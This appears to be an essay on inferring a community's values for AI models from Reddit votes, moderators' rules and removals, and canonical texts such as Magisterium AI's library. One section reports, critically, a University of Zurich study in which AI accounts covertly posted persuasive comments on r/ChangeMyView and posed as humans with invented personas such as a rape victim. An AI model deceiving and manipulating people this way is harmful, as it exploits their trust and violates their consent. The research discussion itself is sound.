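Inferring values from votes requires some idea of why people vote. On r/unpopularopinion, members are supposed to upvote opinions they consider unpopular, so a high score may mean that most of them reject the view. A moderator quoted in *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019) points out that votes are anonymous, so nobody can enforce such a rule. A model trained on those scores would learn from a mix of people who followed the rule and people who upvoted what they liked.

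Votes also influence later votes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) argues that readers often take a comment's visible score as the prevailing opinion, and that some change their own position to match. To that extent, a comment's upvotes are not independent judgements.

Most upvotes probably have little to do with a community's principles. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to name up to three traits that might explain the success of each of 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits. GPT-4o listed "relatable" for 48 percent of the comments and humour for 42 percent. These figures are approximate, since human checkers accepted only 77 percent of the traits in a sample.

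The researchers then compared these traits with two earlier surveys. The traits covered 11 of the 29 kinds of value that Reddit users had named, and 14 of the 21 qualities that moderators said they wanted to encourage. Some gaps were unavoidable, since nobody can tell from a comment's text whether members value a forum for its size. But votes often failed to reward prosocial behaviour, such as politeness and support, which was the quality moderators named most often. In 2016, more prosocial comments were less likely to be highly upvoted in 76 percent of the subreddits with a statistically significant result. In 2022, the figure was 82 percent. Members may upvote unkind comments even if they sincerely want a kinder forum.

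### Do voters penalise dissenters?

For a divided community, it matters whether members who depart from the dominant view receive lower scores. Efstratiou (2024) studied this indirectly in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, by looking at members of four political subreddits, ranging from the far left to the far right, who also took part in r/changemyview. People post an opinion there and ask others to argue against it. Efstratiou matched each of these members with a similarly active member of the same subreddit who had never taken part in r/changemyview.

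The r/changemyview participants received lower average scores than other commenters in all four communities. The gap was 2.5 percent in r/Conservative, 8.1 percent in r/ChapoTrapHouse, 14.2 percent in r/The_Donald and 19.2 percent in r/SandersForPresident, where their comments averaged 8.4 points, compared with 10.2 for the others. The r/Conservative difference was mostly not statistically significant, and all the effects were small relative to how much scores vary. The data cover 2016 to 2019, and Reddit has since banned two of the four subreddits.

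This is only suggestive evidence of a penalty for dissent, because the study didn't check whether the lower-scoring comments disagreed with anyone. The r/changemyview participants also wrote comments that were less hostile and harder to read, which voters may have found less entertaining. Efstratiou cites more direct research, which found that people who left the QAnon conspiracy community had begun to receive lower scores on their dissenting comments before leaving.

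Small average differences could still have a large effect on training data. Efstratiou found that the two groups' scores overlapped heavily in the middle of the range, but people who had never taken part in r/changemyview wrote the highest-scoring comments. A developer who defines valued comments as the top 5 percent, as in VASTU, would therefore select from the scores where open-minded members are probably rarest.

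### Opinions that members keep to themselves

A view can be absent from a community's posts even when nobody penalizes it, because people who expect disapproval may never post it. Political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's "spiral of silence" theory holds that people are less likely to voice an opinion they believe is in the minority. Their silence makes the opinion look even rarer, which discourages others who share it.

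An archive can't show which opinions people withheld, so Zhao, Yang and Bernstein surveyed members of political subreddits for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2026). They used GPT-4 to propose contentious topics with two opposing views on each, such as whether affirmative action counters bias or causes reverse discrimination. Active members checked that the topics were relevant, and the researchers chose 11 for the survey. The participants lived in the United States and had to pass a quiz on what gets posted in their subreddit.

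For each topic, participants chose the view they agreed with, estimated whether most of the subreddit shared it, and rated how likely they would be to post it under their main account. The researchers dropped any view that a participant thought the subreddit should not allow, because the participant might stay silent about it out of respect for the rules. After this and other filtering, 439 responses from 58 people in 12 subreddits remained.

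Participants said they would probably post 27.9 percent of the views they believed were in the minority. For views they thought the majority shared, the paper gives 47.2 percent in one place and 52.8 percent in another. These add up to 100, so one of them may be the share that people would not post. Either way, participants said they were much more willing to post when they expected agreement.

Suppose 60 percent of a forum's members hold one view and 40 percent the other, everyone knows which view is more common, and people post at the rates in the survey. By a rough calculation, the larger side would then write 72 to 74 percent of the posts in the archive. A model trained on pairs chosen by density could favour the larger side's answer almost every time.

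The subreddit r/politics shows some sign of such a distortion. Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4 percent of the content shared there had a liberal leaning, while 58.6 percent of active members described themselves as liberal. The comparison can't show that silence is the cause, since liberals may enjoy sharing news more.

Upvoting was less affected, presumably because it is anonymous. Participants said they would upvote 65.4 percent of the minority views they held and 83.0 percent of the majority views. In the 60–40 forum, the larger side would cast about 66 percent of the upvotes, which is much closer to its actual 60 percent of members than its share of posts. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for other factors. This is a point in favour of votes, though members can only upvote views that somebody else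 was willing to post.

The sample is small, and the survey asked what people would do in an imagined situation, which may differ from what they actually do. It also recorded whether participants thought they were in the minority, and some were probably mistaken. Such mistakes are arguably worse than correct guesses for anyone trying to learn a community's values from its archive, because a view that most members hold could be almost absent if each of them believes the others reject it.

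### The case for posts and votes

Despite all this, posts and votes have advantages as evidence, the most obvious being their low cost. Gerard and Volkova needed only 50 to 1,450 pairs, depending on the subreddit, to reach 95 percent of their method's best accuracy. A volunteer-run forum that could never pay for a survey could afford to use that many.

Posts and votes also come from the community itself. The usual alternative is to hire people to judge answers, but an outsider paid to rate replies on an eating-disorder forum may not know which ones its members find patronising. Asking the members themselves could raise problems of consent and force some of them to relive painful experiences. These are good reasons to start with what members have already written, although using their posts without asking also raises a consent problem.

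The best argument for learning values from posts and votes is that they record what people do. Survey answers depend on memory, self-knowledge and how respondents want to appear. A developer who had only a survey of the climbing forum might never learn how much members admire photographs of soloing. Archives also cover years when nobody ran a survey. Goyal and colleagues used upvoted comments to compare 2016 with 2022 and found that r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum about women's perspectives, had rewarded nearly the same traits in both years.

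Values inferred from posts match survey results in some comparisons but not in others. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, trained classifiers to detect ten basic values, such as tradition and security, in millions of Reddit posts and comments. Tradition came up more in subreddits for American states that surveys found to be more conservative (a correlation of 0.55) or more religious (0.63). But across 32 countries and all ten values, the average correlation with questionnaire results was −0.03. This suggests that a developer should not assume that values inferred from posts would match what a wider group says when asked. It doesn't prove that the posts misrepresent the people who wrote them, because Reddit users are not typical of their countries.

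A reasonable compromise is to use posts and votes to learn how members like an answer to sound and what they consider relevant, but to look for other evidence before the assistant says what they believe about a disputed question. Close votes can help identify those questions with little effort. Lopsided votes are harder to interpret, because they can mean members agree or that dissenters have learned to keep quiet.

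## Moderators

An archive of posts reflects moderators' decisions about what stays up. A developer can also rely on moderators more directly, by asking them what the community wants or by building an assistant from their rules and past decisions. This shortcut is attractive because moderators are easy to find and have already written down part of what the community expects.

Reddit's moderators are volunteers. Each of the site's more than two million subreddits has its own team, which writes the local rules and punishes members who break them, according to *Governing for Free* (2022). Whoever creates a subreddit becomes its first moderator, and moderators then appoint others. Some communities hold elections, but most members never vote on who moderates them. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) surveyed 110 moderators and found that 59 percent of the subreddits had two to ten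 moderators, while only 3 percent had more than 30. Respondents had 5.1 years of experience on average, and one was active in 64 subreddits.

Moderators can approve or remove posts and comments, ban people, and change how a subreddit looks. They also control much of the evidence about how they use these powers, because only a subreddit's own moderators can see the log of their actions. For *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), researchers contacted the teams of 400 randomly chosen subreddits, and 42 shared their logs.

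### From moderation to a model

The easiest way to put moderators' judgement into a model is to paste the rule page into its instructions. But most rule pages cover conduct and reveal little about members' opinions. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 subreddits and used GPT-4o to classify them. About 90 percent of the communities had a rule about what people may post, and 72 percent had one about respecting others. Only 20 percent had a rule about divisive subjects, such as politics. Even such a rule may not reveal what members think. If the climbing forum banned photographs of soloing, a model would learn to avoid them, but it wouldn't learn whether members disapprove of soloing or are just tired of arguing about it.

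Developers can label each past comment in a removal log as removed or left up, then train a model to predict which will happen to a new one. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier tool that learned this way from historical Reddit data and made predictions specific to each community. The "left up" label is ambiguous, because a moderator may have approved the comment or nobody may have reported it.

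Moderators also give or refuse permission. A developer who wants to use a forum's private records or run an assistant inside the forum will normally ask the moderators and treat their answer as the community's, since there is often nobody else to ask.

### Comparing moderators with members

The most direct measurement of how well moderators represent members comes from the debate forum r/ChangeMyView. For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) gathered 441,000 comments from three months of 2021, along with members' reports and moderators' decisions, then surveyed 798 people who had commented on the forum.

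Participants looked at 1,876 comments, nearly all of which somebody had reported. They said whether they would remove each one and whether they expected the moderators to. Next they tried to pick out the forum's five commenting rules from a list that included five fakes, and rated their support for the real ones from 1 to 5. Finally, they went back to the comments with the real rules in front of them and marked which rules applied.

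In the table below, the last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of comments that two participants rated.

| Rule | Average support | Ratings in favour of removal | Pairs who disagreed about removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct replies must challenge the post | 4.5 | 36% | 43% |
| 2. No rudeness or hostility | 4.1 | 43% | 37% |
| 3. No accusations of bad faith | 3.5 | 26% | 28% |
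| 4. Award deltas properly | 4.5 | 12% | 15% |
| 5. Comments must contribute meaningfully | 4.1 | 33% | 32% |

Members liked the rules but were much less keen on enforcement. For four of the five rules, more than 70 percent of participants rated their support at 4 or higher; the exception was the ban on accusing others of bad faith. Although Rule 1 was one of the two most popular, only 36 percent of ratings favoured removing a comment reported under it. Moderators removed such comments about 80 percent of the time, twice as often as participants predicted.

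Moderators could be stricter than members and still agree with them about which comments are worst. To check this, Koshy and colleagues estimated the correlation between members' support for removing a comment and whether moderators removed it. It ranged from 0.15 for Rule 1 to 0.45 for Rule 4 (the paper's abstract gives the lower figure as 0.14). Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate that members' opinions account for about 2 percent of the variation in removals under Rule 1 and 20 percent under Rule 4.

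Participants were hardly better at predicting the moderators' decisions. Their predictions correlated at 0.89 with their own preferences, which suggests they had little other information to use. Reddit hides the text of removed comments, so members rarely see what the moderators consider unacceptable.

Seeing the rules brought the rate at which participants applied them closer to the moderators' actual rate, except for Rule 4. But it didn't clearly improve their agreement with the moderators about which comments to remove. The wording of the rules evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

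### How far to trust the comparison

Koshy and colleagues sent 8,376 invitations, and fewer than one in ten led to a completed survey. Respondents commented less often than the forum's other commenters and had older accounts. To correct for this, the researchers modelled how answers varied with account age, commenting activity, past removals and whether someone moderated a subreddit. They used the model to predict what the forum's commenters as a whole would have said, and the results barely changed.

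The correction can't account for differences nobody measured, such as how much people trust moderators in general. It also leaves out silent readers, because the researchers had no way to find them. People who stopped commenting because they disliked the moderators are missing too, which would make the two sides look closer than they are.

Other features of the study probably make members and moderators look further apart than they are. The survey drew mainly on reported comments, which at least one person had thought acceptable to post and another had objected to. Members and moderators presumably agree more about the many comments that nobody reports. Participants may also have reacted quickly where a moderator would have thought for longer, and some suggested milder penalties, such as a warning.

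The study covers a single community because, of the 20 subreddits whose moderators Koshy and colleagues approached, only r/ChangeMyView's agreed to every part of it. These moderators already publish detailed guidelines and explain most of their removals in public, so members might understand them unusually well. On the other hand, a small forum with few rules might have less to disagree about. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that their trouble recruiting makes the study hard to repeat, and would prefer that communities had tools to run such surveys themselves.

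### Learning from rules or from removals

These results imply that a model would learn different values from moderators' rules than from the same moderators' removals.

If a newcomer to r/ChangeMyView asked whether it is all right to award a delta as a joke, an assistant with the rule page in its instructions would say no, because Rule 4 forbids it. An assistant that had learned only from the removal log might well say yes, because moderators usually respond to a misused delta with a warning and leave the comment up. One moderator told the researchers that they prefer to let people award deltas for whatever reason they like.

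Members seem to hold both views. They strongly support the rule, but few would remove a comment that breaks it. The second assistant would have correctly learned that members tolerate joke deltas but missed that they still think people shouldn't award them.

The removal log for Rule 1 is likely to mislead in the other direction. The rule allows a reply that challenges any part of the post, "however minor". An assistant trained on removals would learn that comments reported under this rule are usually removed, and might discourage replies that most members would leave up.

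The rule page is therefore the better source for a general statement such as "we expect replies to challenge the post", which members seem to endorse. The removal log is better for warning people what is likely to happen to their comment. An assistant can't safely rely on either to tell someone "members here would find this out of line".

### Moderators who disagree with each other

A removal log combines the decisions of several moderators, who may disagree with one another. Before surveying members, Koshy and colleagues asked four of r/ChangeMyView's 19 moderators to judge 134 past comments, with two judging each comment. The two disagreed on about 14 percent of comments (the same paper also gives 16 percent, and *Venire* reports 13 percent). A study cited in *Venire* found 23 percent disagreement on another large discussion forum.

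In this pilot, moderators' judgements differed from the original decision in 26 percent of cases, and members' judgements differed in 30 percent. The sample is too small to support much, but it suggests that some of the apparent gap between members and moderators is inconsistency among moderators. If so, the decision on a comment depends partly on which moderator reviews it, and a model trained on the log will reproduce those differences as if they were community standards.

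Moderators often don't notice when they disagree with each other. Most of the eight interviewed for *Venire* thought such disagreements were rare in their communities, some because their teams were small or their rules straightforward. But the one from r/ChangeMyView pointed out that moderators seldom find out about each other's decisions.

Venire is a system that tries to identify these disagreements before anyone acts. It uses a language model trained on past decisions, each labelled with the moderator who made it. For a new comment, the model predicts what every moderator on the team would do. If p is the share it expects to favour removal, the chance that two randomly chosen predictions differ is:

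disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Venire's disagreement score is highest, at 0.5, when its predictions of moderators' decisions are evenly split, and falls to 0.18 when nine in ten favour the same decision. When it predicts disagreement, Venire recommends that several moderators vote on the comment. It can learn from ordinary logs, even though most comments in them have a decision from only one person.

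In a simulation on a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending a third of cases to a panel gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset built around one of r/ChangeMyView's rules, getting that close required sending 60 percent. Paid raters stood in for moderators in the smaller test, and real teams might behave differently. The method could still help a developer find where moderators are too divided for their judgement to be presented as the community's. It would not help where the moderators all agree but the members disagree with them.

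Some moderators doubt that more consistency is worth the effort. One, who runs a pregnancy support forum and has a job and a child, told the researchers that the forum's two moderators agree "enough". That seems sensible for keeping a forum going, but if a developer builds an assistant from the log of their decisions, it will repeat their compromises to everyone who asks.

### What moderators want, and how members see them

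Moderators may also want a different kind of community than other members do. *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (Weld, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) reports a survey of Reddit users about what they value in their communities. According to Koshy and colleagues' summary of this line of research, moderators tend to value diversity more than other users do, and democracy less.

Moderators may want less democracy than members do because they are unelected and don't want to put their positions to a vote. Some may have a more legitimate concern, having seen outsiders flood a poll. In either case, a developer who asks only moderators how a forum should be run will probably underestimate how much say the members want.

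The survey has limited use for any particular forum. Weld and colleagues reached 2,769 people in 2,151 subreddits, or about 1.3 in each, so they could compare moderators with members across Reddit but seldom within the same subreddit. A forum's moderators could closely match their members on both values and still be part of the overall pattern.

A later study, *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (Weld, Leibmann and colleagues, 2024), used a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments in which people discussed the moderators of their own subreddit. About 40 percent were negative and 9 percent positive. People are probably more likely to mention moderators when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't show how many members dislike them. The classifier also matched human judgement only 72 percent of the time.

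The smallest communities used 6.1 times as much positive language about their moderators as the largest. In most types of community other than news forums, removing an extra 3 percent of content was associated with a rise of 9 percentage points in negative language. Members' views of the moderators tended to improve when the team added someone who was active in the community both before and after the appointment. A developer who can consult only a few moderators might start with people like that.

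Members also seem to like new rules at first. Leibmann and colleagues found that discussion of a community's governance became more favourable right after a new rule, but the effect faded after about six months. Rules about advertising, who may take part, and how to format and tag posts were most strongly associated with favourable views. These findings don't measure representation, because members may be happy with moderators who keep out spam and never think of them as speaking for the community.

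### A moderator on television

Fox News interviewed Doreen Ford, the longest-serving moderator of the subreddit r/antiwork, live on 25 January 2022, according to Know Your Meme. The programme treated her as a spokesperson, which harmed the forum. The subreddit had grown from 180,000 subscribers in October 2020 to almost 1.7 million. The host, Jesse Watters, introduced her as "the person who operates" the forum, as VICE reported in *OK, WTF Is Going On With the Antiwork Subreddit* (2022). The description was fair enough, but operating the forum gave her no particular authority to represent its members on television.

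Members had not elected Ford as a moderator or voted on whether she should give interviews, according to The Next Web's *r/antiwork's train wreck Fox News interview shows moderators aren't leaders* (2022). The other moderators knew about the interview request and advised her to turn it down. Seitz, in *Reddit's antiwork forum shuts down after disastrous Fox News interview*, writes that members had advised against it too. So even without a formal vote, Ford had some indication that others did not want her to do the interview.

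The interview went badly, and many members were angry that somebody they hadn't chosen had discredited their cause. The moderators temporarily closed the forum, blaming "brigading", an organised influx of hostile outsiders, as McGregor (2022) reported in *‘Antiwork’ Reddit forum temporarily shuts down due to ‘brigading’ attack*. The forum survived, as did r/WorkReform, a rival that had meanwhile gained about 435,000 members within 24 hours, according to Brown Political Review's *antiwork and the politics of organization*.

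The new forum's growth doesn't show how many r/antiwork members dissented, since people can join both forums and some may never have belonged to r/antiwork. But the older forum's growth helps explain the revolt. About nine in ten of its subscribers had arrived in the previous 15 months, and many probably joined after Ford became a moderator. Even if she understood the original community very well, she could still have been a poor guide to what most members now believed.

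When r/antiwork reopened, its moderators promised to refuse interviews for the time being and to ask members before accepting any in the future. In the same statement, they introduced another moderator, who turned out to have already recorded several interviews that had not yet appeared.

### Approval without consent

In the other dispute, the moderators claimed to speak for members when they objected to a study. In April 2025, r/ChangeMyView's moderators told its 3.8 million users that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments without saying so. The researchers had been testing whether language models could change people's minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI content (Ho, 2025).

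Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three kinds of reply. The "Generic" replies came from models that saw only the post. For the "Personalization" replies, the models also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from the person's posting history. The "Community Aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that won deltas. They said its replies would match the community's writing style and unspoken norms.

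For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. The accounts posed as human members. According to the moderators, their personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

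Community Aligned replies won deltas 9 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for people's direct replies, 17 percent for Generic replies and 18 percent for Personalization replies. The Community Aligned replies came only from GPT-4o and the other two kinds from a mixture of models, so the comparison doesn't show that imitating the community made a model less persuasive. The results also exclude more than half of the 1,061 posts that the researchers answered, because those posts were later deleted.

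The experiment succeeded with members by the usual signals of acceptance. They awarded deltas, gave the accounts more than 10,000 points of karma (Reddit's measure of reputation), and, according to the draft, never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. A developer who later downloaded the archive would have found these replies among the forum's best.

Members had approved of arguments they believed other people had written, and some of that approval depended on the belief. A story about surviving abuse, for example, carries weight only if it happened. Members who found a reply convincing also had not thereby agreed to take part in an experiment. The Community Aligned model broke a rule about who writes a comment and whether they disclose it. It could not have learned that rule from deltas, however well it was trained, because even a perfect imitation of a delta-winning comment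 would have broken it.

The researchers knew about the rule. They apologised for breaking it but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the study, saying it produced important insights at minimal risk. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. In a second apology, quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they cited the community's disappointment and frustration.

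### Who could have agreed to it?

The moderators thought the researchers should have asked them. One told Retraction Watch that the moderation team is "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who approach it beforehand. The moderator objected to the lack of permission and the manipulation of members, and distinguished the experiment from OpenAI's earlier use of the forum, which used a downloaded copy of its discussions without posting to anyone.

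Nobody held a vote, so it is unclear how many members shared the moderators' view. Their announcement drew about 1,500 comments, and the researchers' apology suggests that the reaction was largely hostile. But people who didn't mind had less reason to reply. The 2022 survey of support for the forum's rules doesn't settle the question either, since none of the five rules it covered was about AI.

Even so, moderators need less authority to refuse an experiment than to permit one, because wrongly refusing only loses researchers a study, while wrongly agreeing exposes members to something they never accepted. This fits Salkin's argument that an unelected spokesperson needs the group's authorisation before making concessions for it. The r/ChangeMyView moderators were probably entitled to say no on behalf of 3.8 million people, most of whom they had never spoken to. If they had said yes, each person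 whose mind the researchers were trying to change would still have had a reasonable complaint.

Koshy and colleagues handled this fairly well. The moderators gave them access to private records and permission to contact members, and each member decided whether to answer the survey. Developers could likewise treat the moderators' permission as necessary for building a forum's assistant, but not as a substitute for asking members.

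### What moderators can reasonably claim

Moderators do the work and see things that other members don't, which is a good answer to much of this criticism. Of the 110 moderators in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, 57 reported spending more than five hours a week moderating, including 14 who spent more than 20. Moderators read the reports, and they see the insults and spam that they remove before most people notice. One moderator interviewed for *Venire* argued that whoever does most of the work should make the decisions, partly because that person has a better sense of how the forum is doing.

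Moderators can also argue that giving members what they want would sometimes defeat the purpose of the forum. The ban on accusing people of bad faith was the least popular rule in the r/ChangeMyView survey. After seeing the results, a moderator explained that the team adopted it "precisely because so many users disagreed" that such accusations were rude. This is a strong defence, because a forum for changing minds needs people with unpopular opinions, who may well leave if others keep accusing them of lying about being open to persuasion. Another moderator said that conservatives, communists and centrists will take part only if they all expect fair treatment. A majority of the members present on a given day might not protect fair treatment for all of them.

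The same argument applies when a community grows suddenly. If a viral video brought 50,000 new people to the climbing forum, most of them might vote to fill it with soloing clips. Moderators who refused would overrule most of the current members for the sake of the people who built the forum and wanted a place to learn to climb safely. Koshy and colleagues accept that moderators may reasonably put long-standing members first during rapid growth, and that protecting minorities or a range of opinions can matter more than matching what members want.

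Moderators' experience gives them a skewed view of the membership. They spend their time on reported comments, so they know much more about the members who cause trouble than about those who never do. They may also be poor judges of their own fairness. *Governing for Free* found that moderators in more hierarchical communities felt more strongly that their community was run fairly, but it didn't measure whether the members agreed. Moderators can appeal sincerely to the forum's purpose and still favour their own side, particularly when the members disagree about what that purpose is.

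A developer should probably trust moderators most about conduct and the forum's purpose. The climbing forum's moderators can say with some authority that nobody may encourage a beginner to climb without a rope, and they can explain which accident led to the rule. But unless they have asked, they can only guess whether members think an experienced climber is wrong to climb without one.

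## Canonical texts

Many communities have written down what they are for. Churches have scripture, creeds and codes of law, and forums have rule pages and founding posts. When moderators defend an unpopular rule by appealing to their forum's purpose, members can reasonably ask where that purpose is written down. A developer can also build an assistant from these texts instead of relying on one person's sense of what the community wants.

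Texts have real advantages over votes and moderators. Anyone can read them, whereas only a subreddit's own moderators can see its log of removals. Most change slowly, and an assistant can cite them by chapter or paragraph, so a doubtful member can check the answer. It is also hard for one faction to rewrite them. Ten new accounts might swing a vote on the climbing forum, but no number of upvotes will add a verse to Leviticus. (A rule page offers much less protection, since one moderator can edit it in a minute.)

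### How Magisterium AI works

The company Longbeard launched Magisterium AI, its Catholic chatbot, in July 2023. Ang (2025) describes it in detail in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*. Longbeard gave Ang, a theologian in Rome, access to confidential material, including feedback from over 350 users. Ang also gave the keynote at a conference on the product, according to Wang (2025), in *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models*. Ang criticises the system in places and declares that he has no conflict of interest, but his study is not an independent audit.

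By Longbeard's count, the library grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed* (2025) put it at 27,000 that July, and Forbes Croatia's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a* more recently put it at over 32,000. The user numbers also come from Longbeard, which reported that 510,173 people had used the system at least once by April 2025, though only 25,973 had registered. Its founder, Matthew Sanders, now claims millions of users in 190 countries, according to Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*.

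Longbeard, a private company, selects the texts in the library that will represent the church. In National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI*, Sanders said that his team watches the websites of the Vatican's doctrinal office and prioritizes uploading new decrees. Users can suggest documents, and the company's robots scan old books in Rome. The Vatican has not formally approved the product, according to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*.

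Most retrieval systems pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the user's question. Magisterium AI lists its sources at the end of each answer, with links to official documents. It runs on existing Gemini and GPT models, but Forbes Croatia reports that Longbeard expects to launch its own model, Ephrem, in 2027.

A passage can closely match a question without being an authoritative answer to it. The Catholic Church's 1917 Code of Canon Law forbade cremation, while the 1983 Code allows it but recommends burial. Someone who asks whether a Catholic may be cremated needs the newer rule, but the two passages could easily get about the same similarity score, so the ranking has to use something else to put the 1983 rule first.

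Under Sanders's stated policy, a newer document takes precedence if it updates a canon or a doctrinal understanding. He admitted in 2023 that the system applied this rule "okay some of the time". Two years later, Ang still treated ranking documents as a problem for the developers to solve, and over 4 percent of the user feedback was about the need to distinguish among them.

Ang proposes weighing a text's recency against its authority and form. Thomas Aquinas should often outrank later theologians on authority. Form concerns wording that has aged badly. Soon after the launch, a user asked why the church does not ordain women, and the system cited a passage attributed to Aquinas about women's "state of subjection". It now bases its answer on the Catechism and a 1994 papal letter. The conclusion is the same, but the developers evidently decided that the older reason should no longer represent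 the church.

When old and new teachings conflict, the system tends to reconcile them. Ang asked it how Aquinas's defence of executing dangerous offenders fits with the current Catechism, which calls the death penalty inadmissible. It described the change as a development of doctrine that reflects "a deeper appreciation for human dignity", which is close to the Vatican's explanation. Some Catholics reject that explanation because they think the new teaching contradicts the old, but the excerpts Ang prints do not mention them.

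The system's use of sources is also hard for users to control or check. In 2025, Ang told it to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican declaration on same-sex blessings that it had overlooked a year earlier, but it cited the document anyway. In another test, he asked about medieval popes who allowed abbots to ordain monks, although canon law reserves ordination to bishops. Its answer attributed these exceptions to the needs of monasteries but cited only the modern Code of Canon Law, so a reader could not check the historical claim. The prayer app Hallow, which offers Magisterium AI, warns users in its *Magisterium AI FAQ* that the tool may misrepresent information and encourages them to consult church documents or a priest.

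### Four choices that a text cannot make

Somebody has to decide which texts count. Catholic Bibles include 2 Maccabees, in which Jewish soldiers pray for their dead comrades, but most Protestant Bibles leave it out. If an AI assistant built for Christians in general is asked about praying for the dead, it may or may not find support in scripture, depending on which Bible the developer put in its library.

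This choice can also make an open question look closed. In Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, Zagano (2025) describes asking Magisterium AI three times what the church teaches about women deacons. It cited two articles from a conservative academic journal and concluded that the church "definitively teaches" that women cannot become deacons. Zagano has long argued for women deacons, but the final document of the church's 2024 synod confirms that the question was open.

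Longbeard could avoid this mistake by admitting only official documents, as one user asked. That user also wanted to exclude popes' remarks to reporters on planes. Ang disagrees because official documents don't answer every question, and because he thinks a pope's teaching depends on what he says, not where he says it. Pope Francis told an interviewer in 2014 that his homilies and statements were magisterium, or official teaching. So Catholics can disagree about which texts are official before they disagree about what those texts mean.

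The same problem would arise on the climbing forum. Suppose its founder opened it with a post welcoming "everyone who climbs, however they climb", and moderators later wrote a rule page and a safety guide. A developer who loads only the rule page and the guide would get a much more cautious picture of the forum than one who includes the founding post.

A developer must also pick an edition, and often a translation. Until 2018, the Catechism allowed the death penalty where it was the only effective way to protect lives, so an assistant with an old copy would give an answer the church has withdrawn. Forum rules can go out of date too, since a developer might copy the page the week before the moderators change it. The choice of translation can matter just as much. Verse 4:34 of the Qur'an concerns what a husband may do about a wife's disobedience. In Abdullah Yusuf Ali's English version, the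 last step is to beat her, with "lightly" added in brackets. In Laleh Bakhtiar's 2007 version, the husband goes away from his wife instead. A user who reads only English would have no way of knowing that the advice depended on the developer's choice of translator.

Precedence matters when two accepted texts conflict. The traditionalist Catholics who object to the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom can point to Pius IX's *Syllabus of Errors* (1864), which condemned the idea that everyone is free to adopt the religion they think true. If the newer document takes precedence, the traditionalists lose before anyone considers their argument. Similarly, if the climbing forum's newest rule bans photographs of soloing, a developer has to decide whether the rule limits the founder's welcome or violates it.

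Members who accept the same text may still read it differently. Exodus 35:3 forbids kindling a fire on the Sabbath. Rabbinic Jews take this to allow a lamp lit before the Sabbath begins, and lighting candles on Friday evening became one of their best-known customs. Early Karaites, who rejected the rabbis' oral law, thought the verse also forbade leaving a fire burning, so they spent the evening in the dark. Retrieving the verse would therefore not settle whether an assistant should recommend candles. A forum rule against "encouraging dangerous climbing" similarly leaves open whether a photograph counts as encouragement. If the developer provides no interpretation, the language model will supply one from its general training.

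### Free Church of Scotland v. Overtoun

In 1904, Britain's highest court decided which of two groups was the real Free Church of Scotland, largely by reading the church's founding documents.

The Free Church began in 1843, when over 450 ministers left the established Church of Scotland, mainly because landowners could impose ministers on unwilling congregations. The ministers gave up their salaries and buildings, but most still believed that the state had a duty to support true religion. "We go out on the Establishment principle," Thomas Chalmers told their first assembly.

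By the end of the century, most of their successors no longer thought this principle was a good reason to stay apart from other Presbyterians. In 1900, the Free Church's General Assembly voted by 643 to 27 to unite with the United Presbyterian Church, many of whose members thought churches should take nothing from the state. The new United Free Church let its ministers hold either view. A small minority, strongest in the Highlands, refused to join. They continued as the Free Church and sued for its property, including the churches, ministers' houses, colleges and funds of about a thousand congregations.

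The Scottish courts ruled against them, but the House of Lords reversed the decision by five to two. The majority treated the property as a trust. People had given money to support a church that held certain doctrines, so the property had to go to those who still held them. The judges' reasoning amounts to a short procedure:

1. Identify the doctrines that were fundamental when the church was founded.
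2. Check whether its founding documents gave it the power to change them.
3. If they did not, award the property to the faction that still holds the original doctrines, whatever its size.

The majority found that the establishment principle was fundamental in 1843 and that the church had no power to abandon it. The United Free Church had not required anyone to give it up, but the judges thought that making it optional was also a departure. By this reasoning, a church can change its doctrine by allowing its ministers to disagree about it.

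The procedure favours the faction that changes least, because the outcome doesn't depend on how many members support a change or how carefully they considered it. If 999 people out of 1,000 adopt a reform after ten years of debate, the one who objects can keep the building simply by holding to the old doctrine, unless the reformers show that the doctrine was not fundamental or that the founders allowed them to change it.

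An assistant that gives priority to founding documents would have the same bias, while one that followed Sanders's policy of putting new documents first would have the opposite bias. If someone had asked the second assistant in 1901 what the Free Church believed about the state, it would have ranked the agreement to unite above the speeches of 1843 and sided with the majority. Sanders's policy helps whoever has the power to issue new documents, which is usually the leadership. Both assistants could truthfully claim to rely only on the church's own texts.

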